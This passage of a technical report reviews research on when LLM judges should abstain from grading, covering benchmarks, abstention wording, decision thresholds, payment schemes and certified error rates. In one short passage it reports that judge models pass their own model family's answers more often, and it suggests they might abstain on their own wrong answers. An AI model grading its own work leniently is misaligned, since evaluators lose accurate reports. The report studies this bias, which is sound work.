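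The physicians also rated how difficult each question was, and the researchers sorted the questions into four tiers by average rating. The table gives the share of answers that judges declined in each tier:

| | Easiest | Second | Third | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians (median) | 2.7% | 4.7% | 6.0% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
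| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.9% | 3.7% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.3% | 7.6% | 7.0% | 7.5% |

The other three models abstained on about 0.1% of answers or fewer. Only GPT-5 Nano shows anything like the physicians' steady rise in abstention rate, and its rate in the hardest tier is based on 11 abstentions.

Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the physicians' consensus almost as well as individual physicians did. It never abstained, even though it disagreed with the consensus on about 12% of answers to the 200 questions that all ten physicians graded. The two models that abstained most, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B, agreed least with the physicians.

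Physicians' abstention rates rose with difficulty partly because of the study's design, since a physician who doesn't know a subject is likely both to call the question hard and to abstain on it. Individual physicians also varied widely. In the hardest tier, the middle half of their abstention rates ranged from 7% to 41%. The comparison is between rates in each tier, so it can't show whether models and physicians declined the same answers. Philipp and colleagues point out that abstention rates alone don't establish that abstaining catches likely errors, and they recommend measuring the error rate among the declined cases.

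The instructions may have discouraged the models from abstaining. The researchers told each model that it was a medical expert but allowed it to abstain only if it lacked medical expertise. The ten sample verdicts they provided were all "correct" or "incorrect". The physicians had the same rules and examples but no assigned role, so the examples alone can't explain the difference. The researchers also ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings.

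### When evidence is missing

An evaluator can test for one kind of abstention without knowing any true scores, by removing evidence and checking whether the judge declines to score. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) built a benchmark of this kind for judges that score responses about images from 1 to 10. It contains 1,804 pairs, each with an original item and an altered version. Some alterations blank the image, delete the question or replace one of them with something unrelated. Others, such as mirroring the image or adding a caption, should make no difference.

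In the main experiment, judges had to give a score. The researchers then had three of them grade the altered items again with a prompt that allowed "N/A" for responses that they couldn't properly evaluate. The judges declined these shares:

| Alteration | GPT-5 mini | Qwen3-VL-8B | LLaVA-Critic-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank image | 8.8% | 16.1% | 4.9% |
| No question | 52.0% | 51.0% | 3.9% |
| Blank image and no question | 87.3% | 95.6% | 20.1% |
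| Unrelated question | 0% | 22.6% | 18.6% |
| Unrelated image | 4.0% | 45.1% | 9.4% |
| Harmless changes | 0% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-VL usually abstained when both the question and the image were missing and almost never did after a harmless change, so they were responding to the missing evidence. LLaVA-Critic, a model trained specifically to grade, still scored four in five responses without the question or the image.

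All three judges did poorly when only the image was missing, even though the researchers had selected questions that required the image. The prompt's wording may have contributed, since its examples of when to answer "N/A" were an instruction or response that is "unclear, nonsensical, or impossible to assess" and did not mention a missing image.

A higher abstention rate is better in only some rows. If the question is unrelated to the response, the response fails to answer it, so the lowest score may be correct. GPT-5 mini never abstained on these items and instead lowered its scores by 99% of the largest possible drop.

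The same measure shows how judges treated the altered items they did score. A fall from 9 to 5, for example, is half the largest possible drop, because the scale ends at 1. With both the image and the question missing, GPT-5 mini's average drop was 0.34 when it had to score every item, and 0.15 on the items it chose to score when it could abstain. The average drops were 0.41 and 0.12 for Qwen3-VL, and 0.42 and 0.24 for LLaVA-Critic.

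A judge that detects the missing evidence can now abstain, so the items it still scores are mostly those where it didn't detect this. The lower figures therefore don't mean that the option made the judges worse. If an abstention counts as a full drop, GPT-5 mini's average rises from 0.34 to about 0.89 and Qwen3-VL's from 0.41 to 0.96, while LLaVA-Critic's falls from 0.42 to 0.39 (calculated for this report).

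When the researchers excluded abstentions, the benchmark's reliability score, averaged over all nine kinds of alteration, fell slightly for each judge: from 0.612 to 0.595 for GPT-5 mini, from 0.660 to 0.607 for Qwen3-VL and from 0.647 to 0.605 for LLaVA-Critic. Lee, Park and Im conclude that the biases they found are not simply a result of forcing judges to score impossible items. That seems right for the blank images, which the judges mostly kept scoring, but it is less convincing for items with neither image nor question, where two of the three judges nearly always abstained once they could.

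### When the criterion doesn't apply

A criterion may also not fit the answer, even when the judge has all the evidence and knowledge it needs. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch had five judges grade the same 5,003 answer-criterion pairs. Two were classifiers (Jev and Perplexity's Decider) and three were language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash).

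The two datasets with only pass/fail criteria supplied 1,225 of the combinations, and no judge abstained on any of them. On the seven datasets with graded scales, each judge abstained between 12 and 36 times. Most of these abstentions came from one criterion applied to 25 chatbot conversations: "The system is able to recover from errors that it makes."

Human raters could also answer "N/A" to this criterion. They did so in 29 of 125 ratings, usually adding a note that the chatbot had made no error. Jev tended to abstain on the same conversations:

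| Raters who answered "N/A", out of five | Conversations | Jev abstained on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 |
| One | 8 | 7 |
| Two or more | 7 | 7 |

The judges' abstentions also overlapped. Of the conversations where Jev or Luna abstained on any criterion, both abstained on the same one in 56%. The overlap with Jev was 72% for DeepSeek and 73% for Gemini. The Decider overlapped somewhat less with the language models, at 42% to 63%. This is the best evidence here that judges abstain on the same answers as people, but it comes almost entirely from one criterion and 25 conversations.

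Jev scored the other eight conversations "No" on error recovery. All eight verdicts contradicted the human labels, as did all seven that the Decider gave. The labels averaged scores only from the raters who gave one, and those raters had probably noticed an error. The judges and the raters may therefore have been answering different questions. Here the abstentions pointed to a faulty criterion, which the evaluator could fix by applying it only to conversations that contain an error.

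Jev also abstained from scoring the factual correctness of eight chatbot replies, most of which contained few facts to check. One was "You're welcome! I'm glad I could help." Human raters, who could not abstain on this dataset, gave six of the eight replies the top score. Either treatment is defensible, so evaluators should specify in the rubric whether a reply without factual claims counts as correct or falls outside the criterion.

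### What changes the abstention rate

Abstention rates depend heavily on the setting. In the experiment by Ling and colleagues, GPT-5.4 Nano answered "Unknown" to 69% of one set of logic questions and 22% of the other. When it graded medical answers for Philipp and colleagues, it abstained on only 0.5%. The task, the instructions and the available evidence all differed, so the cause of the difference is unclear. But an evaluator can't assume a model will abstain as often in a new evaluation as it did in an earlier one.

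The name of the option seems to matter less than its presence. Ling and colleagues found no significant change when they replaced "Unknown" with "Indeterminate" or "I don't know". Even the irrelevant words "Triangular" and "Cerulean" changed the rate by at most 6.2 points. Moving the option within the list changed it by at most 4.1 points. On four-way multiple-choice questions, the models chose "Unknown" less than 8% of the time.

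The researchers infer that models imitate the surface pattern of abstaining, but another reading is possible. The models appear to have been expressing some real doubt, though too readily. One model explained that it had chosen "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. The models also abstained more on longer proofs, and far more on questions whose correct answer was "Unknown".

Telling judges how often to abstain may have a larger effect than the option's name. The default pass/fail prompt in Rao and Callison-Burch's *Autorubric* tells judges to use "cannot assess" rarely. Judges received that instruction on the pass/fail datasets, and none abstained. Judges did abstain on the graded scales, where the option was "Cannot assess / not applicable". Rao and Callison-Burch caution that the scales and the material also differed, so the wording may not be the reason.

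Needless abstention also depends on the choice of model. Among instruction-tuned Gemma 4 models, Ling and colleagues found that larger ones declined fewer of the answerable logic questions. In about 41% of the needless abstentions by their three main models, the model reached the correct answer in its written reasoning but then answered "Unknown". An evaluator can check for the same pattern by reading a judge's explanation for each abstention.

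The effect of reasoning on abstention is less clear. Ling and colleagues recommend extended reasoning to reduce needless abstentions. But the subtitle of *AbstentionBench*, "Reasoning LLMs Fail on Unanswerable Questions", suggests that reasoning may also reduce warranted abstentions. Both findings concern models that answer questions. To test the effect on a judge, an evaluator could change only the reasoning setting and repeat the with-and-without test.

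### Wording the option

The instructions should list the reasons that justify abstaining. A judge model that grades each answer in a separate request can't follow "use rarely" literally, because it doesn't know how often it has already abstained. It can check whether a particular condition holds. The following wording is a starting point (proposed here):

> Give a score whenever the rubric and the supplied material support one. Return CANNOT_ASSESS only for one of these reasons, and name it:
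>
> - Material you need is missing or unreadable. Name the material.
> - The score depends on a fact you can't establish. Name the fact.
> - The criterion has two readings that lead to different scores. State both.
>
> Return NOT_APPLICABLE if the situation the criterion describes never arises. If the candidate left out something the task required, lower the score instead of abstaining.

Separate codes are useful because the two cases call for different responses. An evaluator can drop a criterion that doesn't apply, but may want to find the missing file or ask another judge when the first can't assess the answer. How confident a judge must be before giving a score is a separate choice that the list doesn't cover.

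Requiring a judge to name something specific lets a person check its reason for abstaining. General explanations are less trustworthy. When Ling and colleagues asked models why they had abstained, the explanation in at least 94.6% of cases was that the question had no definite answer, although every question had one.

Telling the judge what to inspect before it scores may also help. When Lee, Park and Im instructed judges to examine the image, the question and the response, the reliability score rose from 0.612 to 0.644 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.660 to 0.694 for Qwen3-VL, but fell from 0.647 to 0.600 for LLaVA-Critic.

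Examples in the prompt can show a judge when to abstain and when to score. For the lab report's graph, one example could show a failed upload, one a graph that the student never drew, and one a faint but readable graph that the judge should still score. But examples don't always help. *AbstentionBench* reports no improvement from adding them to the prompt of a judge that detects whether other models have abstained. Evaluators should therefore compare prompts with and without examples on the same answers.

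Finally, the output should keep abstention separate from every score. One way is to ask the judge first whether it can assess the answer, and request a score only if it can. The data should record an abstention as a code such as "CA" instead of a number, so software can't accidentally average it with the scores.

### Signs of bad abstention

An abstention rate near zero is a warning sign if the judge makes many errors. The rate also limits how many errors abstaining can prevent. GPT-5.4 Nano disagreed with the physicians' consensus on about 18% of answers and abstained on 0.5%. Even if every abstention had prevented an error, abstaining would have removed only about 3% of the judge's errors (calculated here).

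*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports a more extreme case with learner essays. The three language models matched the human score on only 14%, 15% and 30% of 1,548 essay ratings, and abstained once between them. They consistently scored too harshly. A judge that misapplies a scale in this way may not be uncertain about any particular essay, so the remedy is to correct its standard, for example with sample essays for each grade, rather than to encourage more abstentions.

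Abstentions that cluster on one topic may point to a faulty criterion or a gap in the judge's knowledge. If they cluster on one candidate, the comparison may be unfair, since uneven abstention can reverse a ranking even when every verdict the judge does give is right. An evaluator can tell the two patterns apart when candidates answer the same questions. In an invented example with 200 questions, a judge abstains on both candidates' answers to 12 questions, on only A's answer to 8, and on only B's answer to 38. The 12 shared abstentions suggest that those questions are hard, but the imbalance between 8 and 38 needs an explanation. Someone should grade those 46 answers to see whether B's are harder to assess.

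Answers written by the judge's own model need particular attention. Philipp and colleagues found that four of five judge models passed their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points more often than judges from other model families did. Such a judge might also abstain on its own wrong answers instead of failing them.

The last sign is an abstention rate that changes when the evaluator rewords the prompt without changing its meaning. To test this, the evaluator can rename the abstain option, move it within the list and regrade a sample, then compare the changes with those from regrading with the original prompt. The evaluator can also check whether the judge abstains on the same answers each time, because the overall rate can stay constant while the abstentions fall on different answers.

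A stable abstention rate is not enough to show that judges abstain on the right answers. In the logic experiment, when models had declined a question, they declined it again in all three repeat runs 66% of the time, yet most of their answers were correct when they were forced to answer the questions they had declined.

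## Setting the point at which a judge abstains

When Ling and colleagues made models answer the logic questions they had declined, the models got about two thirds of them right. Whether they should have declined depends on how bad an error is compared with an abstention. Declining was sensible if an error is ten times as bad, but wasteful if the two are equally bad. The ratio an evaluator chooses also determines how confident a judge must be before it gives a score.

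### Chow's rule

Suppose a right verdict costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1 and an abstention costs *d*. If the judge's most probable verdict is right with probability *p*, giving it costs 1 − *p* on average, while abstaining costs *d*. The judge should therefore abstain when 1 − *p* is greater than *d*, or

$$p < 1-d.$$

*Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* traces this rule to a 1970 paper by Chow, after whom it is named. No other rule has a lower average loss, because it takes the option with the lower expected loss on every answer. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) still treats it as the standard of optimal abstention.

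If *d* is 0.2, a pass/fail judge should pass an answer that is more than 80% likely to be correct, fail one that is less than 20% likely to be correct, and abstain in between. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, the judge doesn't need to know the exact probability, since the decision is the same at 88% as at 96%. If *d* is 0.5 or more, a pass/fail judge should never abstain, because its more probable verdict is right at least half the time. The models in the logic experiment were right about two thirds of the time, so they were right to abstain only if abstaining was penalized less than about a third as much as an error.

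The evaluator can choose *d* based on what happens to an answer the judge declines to score. Suppose an expert then grades it for $3, and a wrong verdict would do $15 of damage. Then *d* is 3/15, or 0.2. If nobody grades it, *d* depends instead on how much the missing score harms the evaluation, which is harder to estimate in dollars.

The two kinds of error may also deserve different penalties, since passing a dangerous medical answer is worse than failing a good one. If the penalty is 5 for a wrong pass, 1 for a wrong fail and 0.2 for an abstention, the judge should pass an answer only if it is at least 96% likely to be correct, but can fail one that is up to 20% likely to be correct (calculated for this report).

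### Paying people to abstain honestly

An evaluator can apply this threshold directly to a model's probabilities, but can't see how confident a human grader is. Crowdsourcing sites, where many people do small tasks online, typically pay for each completed answer, so graders guess when they are unsure. A different payment scheme can make it worthwhile for them to abstain instead.

If a grader earns a reward of 1 for a right verdict, 0 for a wrong one and *T* for an abstention, a verdict with probability *p* of being right earns *p* on average. The grader therefore does best by abstaining whenever *p* is below *T*. Each reward is 1 minus the corresponding loss in Chow's rule, so *T* = 1 − *d*, where *d* is the loss for abstaining. If an abstention is a fifth as bad as an error, it should earn 80% of the reward for a right verdict.

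The evaluator can pay this way only for answers whose true scores are known. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, mix some of these in with the rest, so that graders can't tell which ones determine their pay. Adding up the payments would give the right incentive, but it would also pay well for useless work, so Shah and Zhou multiply them instead. In their example, *T* is 0.5 and there are three hidden answers. Pay starts at 10 cents, doubles for each right verdict, stays the same for an abstention and falls to zero after any wrong verdict. The table compares this with adding, when both schemes pay at most 80 cents (worked here from their formulas):

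| Grader's verdicts on the hidden answers | Adding | Multiplying |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 80 cents | 80 cents |
| Two right, one wrong | 53 cents | 0 |
| Abstains on all three | 40 cents | 10 cents |
| Flips a coin each time | 40 cents on average | 10 cents on average |

Multiplying keeps the same threshold because scoring one more answer multiplies the expected pay by *p*/*T*, whatever the current pay. This raises the expected pay only if *p* is above *T*.

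Shah and Zhou prove that no other payment rule has the right threshold and also pays nothing to a grader whose attempted verdicts are all wrong. At the threshold, scoring and abstaining must have the same expected pay, or graders would switch at some other level of confidence. A grader who gets one verdict wrong and abstains on the rest earns nothing. If this grader scores a second answer instead of abstaining, the expected pay at the threshold must therefore still be zero. Pay can't be negative, so it must be zero whether the second verdict is right or wrong. Repeating the argument shows that a single error must reduce the pay to zero, however many other verdicts are right.

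This is harsh on careful graders. Someone who scores ten hidden answers and is right 95% of the time would lose everything in 40% of cases. Graders who dislike risk will also abstain too often. For someone to whom four times the money feels only twice as good, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.71 (both calculated here). Shah and Zhou give a version that adjusts for such preferences. They also assume that graders know how likely they are to be right and that every question has one definite answer, which many essay rubrics don't guarantee.

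Shah and Zhou tried the scheme on nine labelling tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 35 workers per task. Workers who could skip questions under the multiplying payment made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted than workers who had to answer everything for a fixed amount per correct answer. The total cost was similar, and majority votes were more accurate in most cases, often with half the errors or fewer. But the trials introduced the skip option and the multiplying payment together, so they don't show how much the payment contributed. Shah and Zhou did not expect workers to respond precisely to the amounts in such short tasks.

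A high threshold also removes useful verdicts. Ding and Zhou (2016), in *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option*, asked how many workers a majority vote needs if an abstention costs as much as a label. Without an unsure option, the main term in their bound on this number is 1/(2μ − 1)², where μ is the workers' average accuracy. If only workers with an accuracy of at least *T* give labels, and they make up a share η of all workers, the term becomes 1/((2*T* − 1)²η).

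Suppose 30% of workers are right 80% of the time. If the other workers guess at random, leaving them out lowers the term from 31 to 9. If the others are right 70% of the time, leaving them out raises the term from 5 to 9 (calculated for this report).

### When some errors are worse than others

On a graded scale, giving a 4 to an answer that deserves a 5 is usually a smaller error than giving it a 1. Chow's rule extends to this case. The judge finds the score with the lowest expected loss and abstains if that loss is greater than *d*.

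Suppose one judge is torn evenly between 4 and 5, and another between 1 and 5. Both have a top probability of 0.5, so a rule based on top probability treats them alike. If the cost is the square of the distance from the true score, the best score is the mean of the judge's probabilities, and its expected cost is their variance. The table adds a judge that leans towards 5 but might give a 1 (worked here):

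| Judge's probabilities | Top probability | Expected cost if every error costs 1 | Expected cost if the cost is squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on 4, 50% on 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 50% on 1, 50% on 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 40% on 1, 60% on 5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 3.84 |

If the penalty is 1 for any error and 0.45 for abstaining, only the judge in the last row should give a score. If the penalty for an error is instead its squared distance, and the penalty for abstaining is 1, only the judge in the first row should give one.

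The point at which a judge should abstain depends on how the evaluator will use the scores. If the scores will be averaged, the size of an error matters, and a judge that can't choose between 4 and 5 should usually give a score because it is likely to be off by at most one point. If only a 5 earns a certificate, the same judge can't determine whether the certificate has been earned, so abstaining makes more sense.

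If the penalty is squared distance, the best score for the judge that rates 1 and 5 as equally likely is 3, a grade it has ruled out. This is another reason to let it abstain.

### Trading coverage for accuracy

As the threshold rises, coverage falls and selective accuracy should improve. A plot of the error rate among committed verdicts against coverage is a *risk–coverage curve*. Suppose a judge grades 100 answers, of which 50 are easy, 30 are moderate and 20 are hard. Its verdicts are right 95%, 80% and 55% of the time, and its confidence matches those rates. The last three columns give the total cost for different values of *d* (worked here):

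| Answers scored | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Cost if *d* = 0.1 | Cost if *d* = 0.3 | Cost if *d* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 82.5% | 17.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Easy and moderate | 80% | 89.4% | 10.5 | 14.5 | 18.5 |
| Easy only | 50% | 95% | 7.5 | 17.5 | 27.5 |

Chow's rule gives the threshold with the lowest expected loss. When *d* is 0.3, for example, the threshold is 70%, so the judge should score the moderate answers and abstain on the hard ones.

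The threshold applies to each answer, while selective accuracy is an average over the scored answers. Requiring 90% confidence on every answer is therefore too strict for an evaluator who wants 90% selective accuracy. The judge would score only the easy answers, giving 95% accuracy at 50% coverage. Also scoring 25 of the 30 moderate answers would lower accuracy to exactly 90% and raise coverage to 75%.

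### When confidence is misleading

The curve depends on the judge's confidence. A judge is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) notes that the probabilities Chow's rule needs are hard to estimate, especially with deep neural networks, which include language models.

Suppose the judge in the table reports 99% confidence on easy answers, 97% on moderate ones and 92% on hard ones. With a threshold of 90%, the judge scores every answer, and selective accuracy is 82.5%. Its confidence still ranks the answers in the right order, so a threshold of 95% would remove the hard ones. An evaluator can find this threshold by checking the judge against labelled answers.

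A confident bias does more damage because it changes the order in which a rising threshold removes answers. Suppose the hard answers are fluent, and the judge is most confident about them. Raising the threshold removes the moderate answers first, giving 83.6% selective accuracy at 70% coverage. Raising it further removes the easy answers and leaves only the hard ones, with 55% accuracy at 20% coverage. No threshold reaches 84% accuracy (calculated here).

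Researchers measure these two faults separately. *Calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. *AUROC* is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, and used the probability it assigned to its verdict as its confidence. The verdicts matched the human majority 72% of the time. The calibration error was 0.22, mostly from overconfidence, and the AUROC was 0.64.

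Asking the judge to state its confidence as a number works even less well. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tested this with four judge models on three benchmarks and found AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.50. Yet stated confidence had the lowest calibration error of the three signals compared in 7 of the 12 model-benchmark pairs. Low calibration error is therefore not enough to make a signal useful for deciding when to abstain. A judge that is right 75% of the time and always reports 75% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't show which answers it should decline to judge.

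### What it takes to certify an error rate

An evaluator can use labelled answers to measure the error rate at a given threshold, but a small sample may be lucky. A *Clopper–Pearson bound* allows for this. At 95% confidence, it is the error rate at which a sample would contain so few errors only 5% of the time. If the judge makes no errors on *n* labelled answers, the evaluator can put the error rate below ε once

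$$(1-\varepsilon)^n \le 0.05.$$

This takes 29 answers for an error rate below 10% and 59 for one below 5%. Any errors raise the requirement (calculated here):

| Errors found | Labelled answers needed for a rate below 10% | For a rate below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 |

Only answers the judge scores count towards these totals, so a judge with 50% coverage needs about 58 labelled answers to yield 29 scored ones. Certifying a judge also takes more data when its true error rate is close to the target. For example, 5 errors in 100 scored answers is not quite enough evidence that the rate is below 10%, but 10 errors in 200 is.

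The bound applies to one threshold that the evaluator chose in advance. If the evaluator instead tries hundreds of thresholds and keeps the most lenient one that passes, that threshold is more likely to have passed by luck. The methods below differ mainly in how they deal with this problem.

### Testing thresholds from strict to lenient

In Jung and colleagues' method, the judge compares two answers, and its verdict counts as right if it matches the human majority. Its confidence comes from *simulated annotators*. The judge receives five examples of one person's preferences and predicts that person's choice on a new pair, then repeats this with examples from four other people. It picks the answer with the higher average probability across the five predictions and uses that average as its confidence. This raised GPT-4 Turbo's AUROC from 0.64 to 0.72 and lowered its calibration error from 0.22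 to 0.10.

For a single judge, the evaluator sets the threshold as follows:

1. Collect human verdicts on a calibration set, which had 500 comparisons in the main experiments.
2. Start with a very strict threshold and count the comparisons the judge accepts and the errors among them.
3. Calculate the highest plausible error rate. If it is within the target, lower the threshold slightly and test again.
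4. Stop at the first failure and keep the last threshold that passed.

Jung and colleagues allow a 10% chance of certifying a bad threshold. The fixed order keeps the chance that low despite the repeated tests, because the procedure can end on a bad threshold only if the strictest bad one passes its test, which happens at most 10% of the time.

The starting threshold can't be too strict, however. With this allowance, certifying an error rate below 10% takes at least 22 accepted comparisons even if none is wrong (calculated here), so a threshold that accepts fewer will always fail. Before looking at the human verdicts, the evaluator should choose a starting threshold that accepts enough comparisons.

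The full method uses three judges. Each comparison goes first to Mistral-7B, a small and cheap model, then to GPT-3.5 if Mistral-7B isn't confident enough, and then to GPT-4 if GPT-3.5 isn't either. A comparison remains unscored only if all three abstain. Each judge has its own threshold, set on the calibration comparisons from which the cheaper judges abstained, and gets a third of the 10% allowance.

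The method guarantees that, for at least 90% of calibration sets, the accepted verdicts will agree with people at the target rate or better. Jung and colleagues checked this on 1,000 random splits of a set of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement. The method scored 55.7% of comparisons and met the target in 90.8% of splits. Accepting GPT-4's verdicts whenever its confidence was at least 90% covered 89.6% of comparisons but met the target in only 42% of splits.

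They also tried GPT-4 with the most lenient threshold whose measured error rate was below 10%, without allowing for chance. This covered 57.7% and met the target in 47.5% of splits. Allowing for chance therefore seems to have reduced coverage only slightly, although the comparison isn't exact because the full method used three judges.

On comparisons of chatbot answers, the method scored 63.2% of the comparisons and agreed with people on 85% of those, whereas GPT-4 without abstention agreed with people about 78% of the time. The judges also tended to decline comparisons that people disagreed about more. On average, 81.5% of human annotators sided with the majority on the declined comparisons, compared with 90.2% on the scored ones.

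### A weaker promise that needs fewer labels

Badshah and colleagues also study comparisons of two answers, but use a confidence signal that takes less computation. A judge may favour whichever answer comes first, so they show it the pair in both orders and average the two probabilities it gives for the same answer being better. In our own example, a judge gives answer A a 95% chance of being better when A comes first, but only 25% when A comes second. The average is 60%, which is close to undecided, even though the judge looked certain in the first order. They then compute the average's *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at 50%, and the judge abstains if the entropy is above a threshold.

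On MT-Bench, this signal gave Qwen2.5-14B an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.70 for the ordinary probability and 0.60 for simulated annotators. The 0.60 figure seems to conflict with Jung and colleagues' results. One reason may be that Badshah and colleagues measured confidence by how many of five simulated annotators agreed, which gives only three possible values, while Jung and colleagues averaged the probabilities.

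To set the threshold, they use 1,000 labelled comparisons from each benchmark and choose the most lenient threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{\text{errors}+1}{\text{accepted comparisons}}\le\alpha,$$

where α is the target error rate. With a 10% target and no errors, ten accepted comparisons are enough, rather than 29. The requirement is lower because the promise is weaker. It says that the error rate among accepted verdicts will be at most α on average over possible calibration sets, so the threshold from any particular set may exceed the target.

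Even this weaker guarantee doesn't hold in general, because the preprint's proof wrongly treats calibration cases and new cases as interchangeable after the threshold has been fitted to the calibration cases.

A counterexample worked out for this report shows the problem. Suppose 20% of a judge's verdicts are wrong, its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, and the target error rate is 10%. In 11% of calibration sets, the ten most confident verdicts will all be right, so at least one threshold will pass. But on average, 20% of the new verdicts the judge accepts will still be wrong.

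The method worked well in the experiments, where confidence was informative. With a 10% target, the average error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9% for all four judges on all three benchmarks. Coverage ranged from 25% to 54% on MT-Bench and from 59% to 98% on RewardBench. The judge with 98% coverage was wrong only about 11% of the time without abstaining, so it needed to abstain only rarely to meet the target.

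The paper also reports higher coverage in most cases than a simple uncorrected threshold. A correction can only make a threshold stricter, so the improvement must come from using a better confidence signal than the ordinary probability, which the simple threshold used.

### Looking for evidence before abstaining

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, by the same three researchers, deals with judges that grade one answer at a time as correct or incorrect. The judge's uncertainty is measured as the entropy of the probabilities it assigns to "True" and "False". If this uncertainty exceeds one threshold, the judge receives the top three web search results and grades the answer again. If its uncertainty is still above a second threshold, it abstains.

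The calibration data consisted of 1,000 answers from each of four question-answering datasets. A separate model labelled each answer by comparing it with the reference, so the error rates measure disagreement with that model's labels.

Web search often let the judge score an answer it would otherwise have abstained from scoring. With a 20% error target, Qwen3-8B could score 7% of its own answers to one set of search-engine questions without web search and 82% with it. But the search results made the judge less certain on 14% to 29% of answers, depending on the dataset.

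The guarantee is that, for any pair of thresholds fixed in advance, the error rate is below the target with 95% confidence. But in the main experiments, the researchers searched many pairs and chose the one with the highest coverage. The measured error rates stayed within the targets on average, but the guarantee doesn't formally apply to a pair chosen this way.

The researchers also tested a corrected version that divides the 5% allowance among all the pairs. If each threshold has 1,000 possible values, there are a million pairs, and certifying an error rate below 10% takes 160 answers without an error instead of 29 (calculated here). With a 10% target, the correction reduced coverage from 63% to 1% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. With a 20% target, it reduced coverage from 100% to 93% on TriviaQA and from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The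 researchers note that the correction is much stricter than necessary, because neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same answers. Testing the pairs in a fixed order, as Jung and colleagues do with single thresholds, might lose less coverage.

A better confidence signal can help more than a better statistical test. When the researchers trained an add-on that predicts whether the judge's verdicts are right, coverage on HotpotQA at a 10% target rose from 4% to 44%.

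The next table compares coverage under the three methods at different error targets. The figures for summaries come from the version of *Trust or Escalate* (2025) submitted for peer review, and those for *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* are without the correction:

| Method, judge and task | 5% errors | 10% errors | 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trust or Escalate*, three judges, summaries | 29% | 56% | 78% |
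| Badshah and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, MT-Bench | 2% | 25% | 80% |
| Badshah and colleagues, Llama-3.1-70B, MT-Bench | 7% | 54% | 95% |
| *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 12% | 63% | 100% |
| *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 0% | 4% | 74% |

The tasks and judges differ too much to rank the methods from the table. The judges are also far weaker than current models, which may reach higher coverage. In every row, though, lowering the error rate from 10% to 5% removes about half or more of the remaining coverage.

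### What the promises leave out

All three guarantees assume that new answers come from the same source as the calibration set. A threshold set on trivia questions has no guarantee on legal ones, and a new version of the judge model needs a new threshold.

Small differences between the calibration and test data may do little harm. Jung and colleagues calibrated their judges on answers from one group of chatbots and tested them on answers from another. The judges still met an 85% target in 91% of splits, although coverage was 55% instead of 63%. This was a fairly mild test because the users and the kinds of question were the same.

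The guarantees also apply to the average over all accepted verdicts, which can hide large differences between candidates. If one candidate wrote a tenth of the accepted answers, the judge could be wrong about all of them and still have an overall error rate of only 10%. Certifying each of ten candidates separately at that rate would take at least 290 labelled answers in total.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* sets a separate threshold for each candidate. On PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure subjects, the judge Qwen3-14B could score 89% of Qwen3-8B's answers within a 10% error target, but only 4% of Llama-3.1-70B's. A single threshold for both candidates could meet the target overall while allowing too many judging errors on Llama-3.1-70B's answers.

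A low error rate doesn't show that the judge can tell right answers from wrong ones. If 95% of a candidate's answers are correct, a judge that confidently passes everything has full coverage and an error rate of 5%. It would meet a 10% target, but its verdicts wouldn't help identify which answers are correct. Reporting the error rates for passes and fails separately would expose a judge like this, because it never fails anything.

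Finally, the guarantees apply only to the answers that the judge scores, so a candidate's average over those answers can mislead even if every score is right.

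## Pooling several judges who may abstain

When several judges grade the same answers, the evaluator can sometimes work out each judge's error rates from how often they agree, without an answer key. Abstentions make this method easier to test. But the method relies on judges making mistakes independently, and model judges often make the same ones.

### Inferring error rates from agreement

The standard method is the Dawid–Skene model (1979), which gives each judge a confusion matrix and assumes that judges err independently given the true score. Under this assumption, one judge passing a wrong answer does not make another judge more likely to pass it.

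A simple case shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose three pass/fail judges are each as accurate on correct answers as on wrong ones. If judge *i* is right with probability *p*ᵢ, and judges *i* and *j* agree on a share *A*ᵢⱼ of answers, independence implies

$$2A_{ij}-1=(2p_i-1)(2p_j-1).$$

Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of answers, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The left-hand sides of the three equations are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Since (2*p*₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, judge 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for judge 2 and 70% for judge 3. With only two judges, there would be one equation for two unknown accuracies.

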